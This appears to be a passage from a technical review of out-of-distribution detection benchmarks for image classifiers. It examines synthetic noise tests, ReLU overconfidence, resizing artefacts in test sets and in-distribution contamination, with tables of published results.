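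A detector can therefore do well on SVHN by flagging simple images, regardless of what they show. Bomatter and colleagues found signs of this in the images that typicality rated most anomalous, which were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds rather than house numbers. SITN had a milder form of the problem because its model also had trouble turning large plain areas into normal-looking noise.

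Dataset pairs with similar image statistics are a better test of whether a density model has learned anything about objects, and the remedies have achieved much less on these pairs. On CIFAR-100, PixelCNN++ reached 53.5% with the complexity correction and 68.5% with Outlier Exposure, while a classifier with plain MSP scored 87.9%.

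## Noise, blobs and blank images as tests

Random noise, blobs and plain black images show no objects, so detecting them is no evidence that a detector can recognise an unfamiliar object. They are still useful for finding faults, such as a detector accepting a black image as an ordinary photograph. Averaging scores on these sets with scores on photographs is a problem because the scores on synthetic images are unstable and can dominate the result.

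### The case for synthetic images

A covered camera lens gives a black picture, an overexposed sensor gives a white one, and a damaged sensor may give something close to noise. Any reliable out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should reject all of these. They are also clearly OOD, whereas a photograph from an OOD dataset may have an object from a training class in the background.

Another advantage is that whoever generates the images controls exactly how two sets differ, so a detector that passes one and fails the other has a specific fault. For example, a detector that rejects plain images in random colours but accepts pure black ones has a problem with black, not with blank images in general.

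These tests are also harder than they look. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied MSP to a scene classifier, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.6%, but its AUROC was 47.7% on Rademacher noise and 41.9% on blobs. The classifier was therefore usually more confident about a blob than about a real scene.

### The case against

In practice, nobody deploys a classifier on Rademacher noise, and real sensor noise usually lies on top of a scene. Simple rules can catch pure noise and blank images, since neighbouring pixels in random noise don't match and a black image has no variation. A system could run these checks before classification, and a detector can pass the tests by doing something equivalent, without using any information about what the images depict.

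Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) provide good evidence for this objection in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and a second with noise as half of every batch, to lower its confidence on the noise. They made the noise from random values or the shuffled pixels of training images, then blurred it and stretched it to full contrast.

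A third network was trained on worst-case noise. For each noise image, an algorithm searched for the change that most raised the network's confidence, moving each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the AUROC of MSP for the three networks, in percent.

| OOD test set | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
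| Worst-case noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms from LSUN | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet without classes similar to CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

Training on noise made noise detection perfect but did not improve detection of photographs of objects and classrooms. Detection of SVHN improved a lot, perhaps because its images of house numbers are smooth, like the blurred noise.

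In the second row, the network that scored 100% on random noise was extremely confident about slightly altered noise, which still looked nothing like a CIFAR-10 picture. A perfect score on random noise therefore doesn't mean the network is unsure about everything that looks like noise.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that classifiers built from ReLU units, the most common type, become ever more confident as an input moves far away from the training data. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

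For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, such a network is just a linear formula. The logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend on the pattern. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, meaning regions without dents or holes. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight line, and a straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
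2. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V.
3. Let m be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over class k is α(v_m − v_k) · x + (a_m − a_k), which grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of class m is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As every lead grows, this approaches 1.

If the logit for class m is 0.5α larger than the logit for each of the nine other classes, the softmax probability of class m is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

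The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical, which is almost certain in a trained network, and it excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only slows the growth. Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Each of their logits is a sum of terms that shrink towards 0 with distance from the training examples, so far from those examples all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

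The theorem requires α to grow without limit, which is impossible for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem gives no reason to expect high confidence on ordinary noise, whose values are all within the normal range.

To test images within the valid pixel range, they multiplied uniform noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the results to that range. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After clipping, the CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images, and the CIFAR-100 network on 99.8%.

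At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the pictures are mostly white with darker specks. They are valid images, somewhat like badly overexposed photographs. The experiment, guided by the theorem, shows that the failure occurs in real images. Training on worst-case noise reduced the share of overconfident predictions to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0% for CIFAR-100.

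### The 17 unit-tests

The theorem concerns a classifier's outputs. Detectors that use its internal features can fail on synthetic images too, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found with 17 "OOD unit-tests" for ImageNet classifiers. The name comes from programming, where a unit test checks one small part of a program. Each test has 400 images in the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures:

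- **Unrelated pixels (4 tests):** uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, and photographs with their pixels shuffled.
- **Smooth patterns (5 tests):** three kinds of heavily blurred noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and blobs.
- **Blank images (4 tests):** black, white, random shades of grey, and random single colours.
- **Bands (4 tests):** three bands of random colours, three bands with every colour channel fully on or off, horizontal stripes, and vertical stripes.

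The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the synthetic images, and a strong detector should fail no tests.

Many detectors did much worse. The Mahalanobis detector and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks, although both can do very well on natural photographs. ViM measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

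The table shows the share of images that each of three networks accepted. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and "pre-trained" means the network first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The last column shows the average miss rate on natural photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand for ImageNet objects.

| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Rademacher | Horizontal stripes | Photographs |
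|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 65.8 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 47.2 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 | 0 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 0 | 41.5 |
| Vision Transformer, pre-trained | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 32.6 |
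| Vision Transformer, pre-trained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

Without pre-training, ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and Rademacher image. The pre-trained version with ViM is more troubling, because a test on photographs alone would make it look like an improvement. It missed 41.5% of photographs, against 47.2% for MSP, but it would have accepted every black image, such as a picture from a covered camera.

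A detector can do well on photographs and still pass the unit-tests. The pre-trained Vision Transformer with Mahalanobis passed all 17 and had the lowest miss rate on photographs of all the combinations tested.

Cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of an image's features with the class averages, also did fairly well, failing several tests on just 7 of the 26 networks. This is possibly because blank images produce unusually small feature values, which can seem typical when measured by distance, but their size doesn't affect cosine similarity. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

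Their results also support the objection that a detector can pass the unit-tests without recognizing what an image shows. On BiT-s, an older type of network trained only on ImageNet, Mahalanobis passed every unit-test and accepted none of the test images, but it missed 83.5% of the natural photographs. MSP on the same network failed eight unit-tests but missed fewer of the photographs (78.8%). Anyone choosing between the two by unit-test results would have picked the worse detector of unfamiliar objects.

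### Why pass or fail is better than an average

Suppose one detector accepts every black image but none of the images in the other 16 tests, while another accepts 5.9% of the images in each of the 17 tests. Both have an average error of 5.9%, but the first will fail every time someone covers the camera, and the second has no comparable weakness. Listing the failed tests shows this difference, which the average hides.

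The same thing happens with real detectors. Mahalanobis on the pre-trained ConvNeXt had an average error rate of about 21% across 17 tests, but its rate was not close to 21% on any of them. It failed four tests badly and had an error rate of 5% or less on the other 13.

A percentage isn't very meaningful for some of these sets. The 400 black images differ only in size and format, so they are practically identical once resized for the network, and the detectors in the table accepted either all of them or none. Averaging such a result with miss rates on varied photographs counts what is practically one image as a whole test set.

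A pass mark also suits these tests because a reliable detector should handle black frames however rarely they occur. Nobody knows how often a given camera will produce them, so they can't be weighted sensibly in an average. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore leave the unit-tests out of their summary scores and suggest reporting the number of failures separately. They also suggest the 10% limit, which a user with stricter needs could lower.

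Blank images would probably be a problem for density models too, since these tend to give simple images high likelihoods. A detector that flags only low likelihoods could easily accept a blank image.

SITN, a 2026 method by Bomatter and colleagues, does not use likelihood but has a related weakness. Of the artificial alterations to CIFAR-10 pictures that they tested, it did worst on reduced contrast and fog, which both make a picture flatter, as a dirty lens might. The altered pictures still show CIFAR-10 objects, so this tests covariate shift, but they resemble a failing camera's output more closely than pure noise does.

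### The same baseline in two papers

The Outlier Exposure paper and the later paper on pre-training share two authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika. Both report MSP results for a Wide ResNet 40-2 trained from scratch, on almost the same test sets. Neither paper compares its baseline with the other's, but a pattern appears when their tables are set side by side. The figures are AUROC in percent, and the two averages over photographs are calculated from the published results.

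| OOD test set | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure paper | CIFAR-100, pre-training paper | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure paper | CIFAR-10, pre-training paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.7 | 48.8 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Rademacher noise | 79.4 | 52.3 | 79.9 | 97.5 |
| Blobs | 75.3 | 85.9 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| Textures | 73.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| SVHN | 71.4 | 74.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Places365 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
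| LSUN | 70.7 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| The other CIFAR set | 75.4 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Mean of the five photographic sets | 73.1 | 73.6 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Mean of all eight sets | 73.1 | 69.4 | 89.3 | 91.5 |

The two papers' results on photographs mostly agree to within half a point. The main exception is SVHN, with a gap of 3.1 points for the CIFAR-100 network. On synthetic images, that network's results differ by 11 to 27 points, and the later paper's scores are lower on noise but higher on blobs. For Tiny ImageNet, the two papers' scores also nearly match on Places365 (76.9% and 76.8%) but not on blobs (48.2% and 76.2%).

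The training recipes don't explain the gap, since both papers describe 100 epochs of training, a dropout rate of 0.3 and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika report how much their runs varied, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Another possible explanation is how the inputs were scaled. The Outlier Exposure paper standardises each colour channel, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. For CIFAR-10, one standard deviation is roughly a quarter of the brightness range. If Rademacher values of −1 and 1 went straight into that network, the noise had only about half the possible contrast. On a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white, the same values give full contrast. The pre-training paper doesn't state its scaling, so this is a guess.

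An average that includes noise can be misleading. Averaged over all eight test sets, the later CIFAR-100 baseline is 3.7 points worse than the earlier one, but on photographs alone it is 0.5 points better. The later CIFAR-10 baseline is 2.2 points better over all eight sets but 0.3 points worse on photographs. Differences this large could be mistaken for progress. The average gain from pre-training would have been 10.0 points instead of 13.7 if it had been measured against the earlier paper's CIFAR-100 baseline.

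Even a small change to the scoring formula can greatly change results on noise. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced MSP with a score that uses all the class probabilities, on a Tiny ImageNet network already trained with Outlier Exposure. AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the average over eight sets rose from 92.2% to 95.5%. The noise set accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise in the average. An average gain of two or three points on a suite that includes noise is therefore weak evidence of better detection unless results on the photographic sets also improve.

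## Controls for resizing artefacts and simple pixel statistics

On ODIN's resized test sets, rules that cannot recognise anything match or beat trained classifiers, largely because careless shrinking left artefacts in the images. Several research groups used such rules to check whether a detector needs some grasp of what photographs show, which is why photographs seem a fairer test than noise.

### Three Gaussians fitted to pixel values

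Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, built a detector that uses no neural network or class labels. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to CIFAR-10's pixel values, separately for each colour channel, and scored each new image by the likelihood of its pixels under that mixture.

| OOD images | Average precision | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 96.84 | 50 |
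| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 99.03 | 50 |
| LSUN (crop) | 58.06 | 50 |
| LSUN (resize) | 99.77 | 50 |
| iSUN | 99.21 | 47 |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class | 11.17 | 10 |

Average precision is a way of calculating AUPR, so the chance level is the share of OOD images in the test. The chance levels for the first five rows assume that Ahmed and Courville used each set in full against CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. For the last row, they treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as OOD and the other nine as ID, then averaged the ten results.

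The drop from 99.77% to 11.17% slightly exaggerates the contrast, because average precision also falls when OOD images are rarer. Relative to chance, the detector still goes from nearly perfect to nearly useless. Plain MSP averaged 34.92% on the same held-out classes, so a trained network picks up some information about objects beyond pixel values alone.

Cropped LSUN is the exception among the five outside sets. Ahmed and Courville looked at its images and found that most were patches of uniform colour and texture. A measure of edge strength, with weak edges marking an image as OOD, reached about 87.5%. They chose this second rule after seeing the test images, so they did not show that any single crude rule works on all five sets.

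Liang and colleagues made the cropped Tiny ImageNet set by cutting patches from the 64×64 images without shrinking them, yet the pixel detector still scored 96.84% on it. Their resizing therefore can't be the only reason why datasets can be told apart by their pixel values.

### How shrinking creates false detail

Shrinking a 256×256 photograph to 32×32 replaces each 8×8 block of pixels with one pixel. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of the block's 64 pixels, and plain linear interpolation blends the four around a single sampling point. Neither method uses the rest of the block.

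This distorts fine detail such as railings, leaves or woven cloth, where light and dark alternate too closely for the spacing of the sampling points. Whether a sample is light or dark then depends on exactly where it falls. This effect, called aliasing, produces jagged edges, stray dots and broad stripes that were not in the scene. Averaging the whole block avoids most of it by blending fine detail into an intermediate shade.

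Take a row of 64 pixels with stripes five pixels wide, starting with black (0) and alternating with white (255). Shrinking it to eight pixels gives:

| Method | The eight new pixels |
|---|---|
| Copy every eighth pixel, starting with the first | 0, 255, 255, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255 |
| Blend the middle two pixels of each block | 0, 0, 128, 255, 255, 0, 0, 128 |
| Average each block of eight | 96, 96, 128, 159, 159, 96, 96, 128 |

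The first two results have stripes at full contrast, but at the wrong scale. One cycle of dark and light now spans five new pixels, or 40 old ones, instead of the original 10. Averaging leaves the false stripes with only a quarter of the contrast.

Neighbouring pixels therefore differ much more after careless shrinking. Compared with averaging, the sum of squared differences between neighbours is about 27 times as large for copying and 16 times as large for blending two pixels.

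The same method name can refer to different ways of shrinking an image. Pillow, a widely used Python image library, widens its "bilinear" filter when shrinking an image to cover the whole block, while other software may blend only the nearest four pixels. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report that linear interpolation, which they say earlier papers often used, caused severe aliasing and made OOD images easy to detect. They switched to Lanczos interpolation, a smoother method.

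### A smoothness score and the corrected sets

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed artificial noise in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files that Liang and colleagues had released, and blamed an incorrect resizing procedure. To find out how much the noise gives away, they measured the roughness of each image:

TV(x) = sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

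S(x) = | TV(x) − average TV of the training images |

TV stands for total variation. An image gets a high anomaly score if it is much rougher or much smoother than a typical CIFAR-10 picture. The table compares the AUROC, in percent, of this score with that of MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier from the same paper.

| OOD test set | Smoothness score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 95.7 | 90.7 |
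| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

On both resized sets, a single statistic calculated from raw pixels beat a trained classifier. The same statistic detects SVHN nearly as easily, presumably because images of house numbers are unusually smooth.

Tack and colleagues made the replacement sets marked "FIX" with a standard PyTorch resizing function. The smoothness score is close to chance on these sets, as it is on CIFAR-100. CIFAR images are also shrunken web pictures, but they are about as smooth as properly resized photographs. The original shrinking therefore probably averaged neighbouring pixels, which would explain why CIFAR images lack the trace.

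The corrected sets differ from the old ones in their source images as well as their resizing. LSUN (FIX) has 1,000 images from each of ten scene classes in LSUN's training split, whereas the old set came from the test split. ImageNet (FIX) has 10,000 images from 30 ImageNet classes instead of Tiny ImageNet's 200. Tack and colleagues left out airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10.

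They ran eight methods on both versions, and every score was lower on the corrected sets. Four of the methods trained without class labels, and these lost 7.2 to 11.5 points of AUROC on LSUN and 4.3 to 8.5 on ImageNet. The four that used labels lost between 0.9 and 4.2 points. The order within each group stayed the same, but the comparison between groups changed a lot:

- **Rot+Trans** trains a network without class labels to recognise how an image has been rotated and shifted. It scored 92.8% on resized LSUN and 81.6% on LSUN (FIX).
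- **SupCLR** uses labels to pull the features of images from the same class together. It also scored 92.8% on resized LSUN, but 91.6% on LSUN (FIX).

The two appear equally good on the old set but are ten points apart on the new one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) also reports results on both versions of LSUN, and here the ranking of methods changes. CSI, the method that Tack and colleagues introduced, falls from 97.5% on the old images to 90.3% on the corrected ones. A detector that uses features from SCAN, an image-clustering method, only falls from 92.4% to 92.1% and so overtakes CSI. The resizing also affects which network works best for the paper's own method. The smaller of two networks leads the larger by 98.6% to 95.4% on the old images but trails it by 94.3% to 95.7% on the corrected ones.

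### Changing only the interpolation

In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) controlled for differences between source photographs by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images with four of Pillow's methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing causes the most aliasing, and they consider it the most similar to the old resized LSUN. The table shows the share of OOD images that each detector missed when its threshold was set to keep 95% of ID images.

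| Detector | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, bilinear | CIFAR-10, bicubic | CIFAR-10, Lanczos | CIFAR-100, nearest | CIFAR-100, bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 52.4 | 83.3 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 77.6 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 74.0 |

Energy combines all the logits into one score. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether a network's internal features are correlated in the usual way. Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, AMP, compares each test image with several reference images and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree.

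For a CIFAR-10 network, changing the resizing method took the Gram-matrix detector from missing almost no images to missing nearly half. It was the best of the four detectors with nearest-neighbour resizing, third with bilinear and last with the other two methods. The photographs and networks stayed the same, so the resizing must have caused the difference. This is probably because the detector uses correlations between features, which capture texture, and aliasing appears in texture.

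The other three detectors lost only 3 to 8 points on CIFAR-10, but all four lost at least 11 on CIFAR-100. Aliasing therefore affects most detectors to some degree, but how much depends on the detector and the training data, so readers can't correct old results by subtracting an average loss.

### Cases where the flawed images are harder

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern for ImageNet. Their KNN+ detector, which measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, missed 29.9% of the resized ImageNet set and 25.9% of the corrected one. SSD+, which uses the same network with Mahalanobis distance, missed 45.6% of the resized set and 32.3% of the corrected one.

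The two sets contain different photographs, which could explain the reversal. The network could also explain it, because a trace in the pixels makes images easy to detect only if the network's features respond to it. Sun and colleagues trained their network with the same supervised contrastive loss as SupCLR, the method that lost least on LSUN in Tack and colleagues' experiments.

ODIN is harder to judge because its reputation rests partly on results that Liang and colleagues reported on the flawed sets. In Cho, Seol and Lee's *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021), ODIN loses its advantage over MSP on corrected images, scoring 83.2% on LSUN (FIX) against MSP's 84.3%. Wang and colleagues found that ODIN led MSP by only 0.1 to 0.5 points on Lanczos-resized LSUN images for two CIFAR-10 networks.

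But ODIN also did worse than MSP on SVHN in Cho and colleagues' experiments, and those images have no artefacts from bad shrinking. In Sun and colleagues' results, ODIN reduced the miss rate on cropped LSUN, whose images were not shrunk, from 45.2% to 10.9%. The flawed images may have inflated ODIN's results, but differences in networks and tuning matter too.

### Which sets have the fault

There is direct evidence of resizing artefacts in resized LSUN and resized Tiny ImageNet. In their list of datasets, Liang and colleagues say these sets were downsampled but don't name the method. They put most of their sets online as finished files, as DeVries and Taylor note, so later researchers could use images with these artefacts without resizing anything themselves.

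For iSUN, the evidence of resizing artefacts is indirect but fairly strong. The three-Gaussian detector reached 99.21% on it, similar to its results on the two resized sets. Sun and colleagues reported that the Mahalanobis detector, applied to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, missed 6.0% of iSUN images, compared with 67.7% of cropped LSUN images and 83.5% of Places365 images. All three sets show scenes, so content is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Running Tack and colleagues' smoothness score on iSUN, which they did not do, would be a simple check.

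Downsampled ImageNet should have much less aliasing, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues made it with the box method, the block averaging in the third row of the stripe example. This is an inference from the method, since none of these experiments measured aliasing in Downsampled ImageNet. It applies only to the 2017 dataset, not to the 2016 release for generative models. Some faint false patterns can survive box averaging, and the images may differ from CIFAR in other ways, such as colour or contrast.

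The fault may partly explain why training on random patches of Downsampled ImageNet helped much more on resized LSUN and iSUN than on Places365 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The network may have learned to flag any image rougher than a CIFAR picture, though nobody has tested this on the corrected sets.

### Use of the old and corrected sets since 2020

Some researchers changed their tests quickly. Cho and colleagues report only the corrected versions of LSUN and ImageNet. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) includes LSUN (FIX) as a test set and uses a corrected version of Tiny ImageNet for training and tuning. OpenOOD leaves out ODIN's resized sets.

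*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests on LSUN (FIX) but also on ImageNet-Resize, which it lists among three "hard" sets that Tack and colleagues proposed. If the name refers to ODIN's images, as it appears to, this is the set Tack and colleagues warned against. The paper highlights its miss rate of 4.65% on this set, which is 2.55 points lower than Outlier Exposure's 7.20%. On CIFAR-100, where the resizing fault can't help, the gain is 0.45 points.

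In 2026, Shen and colleagues still used resized LSUN and iSUN as two of their five test sets, so 40% of their average comes from images with a known or suspected fault. The same two sets contribute a third of the average over the older list of six natural-image sets. Readers can exclude them only if a paper reports results for each set separately.

### When detecting a foreign source is useful

A defender of the old sets could reply that the detector worked correctly, since the images do come from another source and there may be good reason to detect that. For example, a hospital's classifier might always receive scans from one machine through one resizing program. If an update switches the program to nearest-neighbour resizing, the classifier may start making errors, and a detector that reacts to aliasing would give a useful warning.

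This reply holds when the way an image was processed is itself a sign of trouble. Even then, a high score doesn't justify a complicated detector, because the smoothness score achieves the same result with two lines of arithmetic.

The pixel detector fails when unfamiliar objects are photographed and processed in the same way as familiar ones. A wildlife camera, for example, applies the same lens, compression and resizing to a new species as to known ones, so these steps leave no difference to detect. Holding out a CIFAR-10 class imitates this situation, and the pixel detector did barely better than guessing in that test. Ahmed and Courville add that a classifier should tolerate changes in camera or compression instead of flagging them.

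The reply also does not account for false alarms on badly shrunken photographs of CIFAR-10 objects, which the classifier may still label correctly. A direct control would be to shrink new photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the faulty method and run the detector on them. If it flags them as often as it flags resized LSUN, it is responding to the resizing rather than the scenes.

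## Hand inspection of test images for known classes

Under the standard protocol, an image counts as OOD if it comes from an OOD dataset, regardless of what it shows. Researchers who inspected the images found that many contain classes the model had learned. The problem is moderate for CIFAR-10, larger for CIFAR-100 and severe for ImageNet, where more than half the images in some test sets were in-distribution.

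### Known classes in the CIFAR test sets

Tiny ImageNet includes six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat, as well as frogs and birds. A CIFAR-10 network that confidently calls a golden retriever a dog is right, but the usual protocol counts this as a detection error. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched the test sets for such images. They first marked every class that matches a CIFAR class. Then they searched the other classes for individual pictures that also show a CIFAR object, such as a picture of a bucket with a dog in it.

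| Test set | Images | With CIFAR-10 classes | With CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
| The other CIFAR set | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Almost no LSUN images show CIFAR-10 classes, but nearly a quarter show CIFAR-100 classes, presumably because CIFAR-100 includes bed, chair and bridge, which often appear in pictures of rooms and places. The older list of six natural-image sets includes LSUN twice, so CIFAR-100 averages over that list probably count some ID images as OOD. The cropped version may have fewer ID images, since a small patch of a bedroom can miss the bed.

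The OpenOOD suites use these counts, but apparently not for every pair. The first version of *OpenOOD* leaves out the 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images for CIFAR-100, but it leaves out 1,305 Places365 images for both CIFAR datasets. That is the count for CIFAR-10's classes, none of which are in CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues also use the same far-OOD sets for both datasets in version 1.5. If these descriptions are accurate, the CIFAR-100 test still includes between 1,422 and 2,727 Places365 images with CIFAR-100 objects, which is 4 to 8% of its Places365 images.

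### What changed after relabelling

Yang and colleagues kept the test images that showed known classes but moved them to the ID group. They also replaced nearest-neighbour resizing with bilinear resizing. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's miss rate rose from 0.46% to 55.0%. Their appendix reports the steps separately, and most of the increase came before the relabelling.

Each cell gives FPR95 (the share of OOD images missed), then AUROC, for a CIFAR-10 network. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers. UDG, the paper's own method, searches the training outliers for ID images and treats them as ID.

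| Tiny ImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD | UDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test split, nearest-neighbour | 0.46 / 99.8 | 1.56 / 99.5 | 0.01 / 99.9 | 12.3 / 97.9 |
| Validation split, nearest-neighbour | 14.3 / 97.3 | 22.8 / 95.9 | 59.1 / 93.3 | 18.3 / 96.7 |
| Validation split, bilinear | 49.9 / 88.3 | 45.6 / 90.2 | 61.5 / 89.3 | 43.7 / 91.0 |
| The same, after relabelling | 55.0 / 88.8 | 50.6 / 90.4 | 68.6 / 88.9 | 48.3 / 91.1 |

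Relabelling raised the miss rates by 5 to 7 points and changed AUROC by at most half a point. The ranking of the four methods by miss rate did not change.

Correcting the labels made the miss rates worse, probably because the detector must now accept 95% of a mixed ID group that includes Tiny ImageNet's dogs and cats. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 produce lower confidence scores for these images, so the threshold must be more lenient, and more OOD images get through. Deleting the mislabeled images, as the OpenOOD suites do, avoids this side effect.

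The paper's accuracy figures support this explanation. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, labelled 95.0% of CIFAR-10's own test images correctly, but 92.5% when the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images were added, so it was right on about 72% of the added images. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 41% on the 2,502 added images. The added images show known classes, but a warning about them would often be useful because the classifier mislabels so many of them.

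The top row of the table also helps separate the effect of faulty resizing from that of unfamiliar objects. About 12% of Tiny ImageNet images show CIFAR-10 classes, but ODIN accepted only 0.46% of the set. Even if every accepted image showed a CIFAR-10 class, ODIN would have rejected 96% of the images showing those classes. By the same calculation, the energy score rejected at least 87% of them. Both figures assume that the test split contains roughly as many known objects as the validation split. The detectors were rejecting badly shrunken photographs of familiar animals, so their near-perfect scores are not evidence that they recognised unfamiliar objects.

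### The ImageNet audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers and searched them for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of a set of plants from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife photographs. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. With 400 images, the sampling error is within about five percentage points for Places and two for the plants, much smaller than the differences between the sets.

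Under their rule, an image is OOD only if it shows no object from any ImageNet class, even in the background. They distinguish two ways a test set can break this rule.

Categorical contamination comes from the choice of classes. The Places test set has classes for hayfields and cornfields, and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn, so nearly every hayfield or cornfield image is in-distribution. Other researchers had picked the test set's 50 kinds of place because they were supposed to be absent from ImageNet.

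Incidental contamination depends on the individual image. "Sky" is not an ImageNet class, but a photograph of the sky may contain a plane. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras. Such cases are hard to spot from class names, so someone has to look at the images. When an earlier team removed the four texture categories that match ImageNet classes, such as honeycombed and cobwebbed, the share of in-distribution images in Textures fell only to 20.0%.

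### The effect on the miss rate

Suppose a share c of the "OOD" images is really ID. Let f be the miss rate on the images that are truly OOD, and a the share of the ID images that the detector accepts. Then:

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × f + c × a

The threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ID images, so a is 0.95 if the mislabelled images are like ordinary ones. On Places, where c = 0.595, a perfect detector (f = 0) would still have a measured miss rate of 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%. The table gives the same calculation for other sets in the audit.

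| Test set for ImageNet classifiers | Images with ImageNet objects (%) | Measured FPR95 of a perfect detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 |

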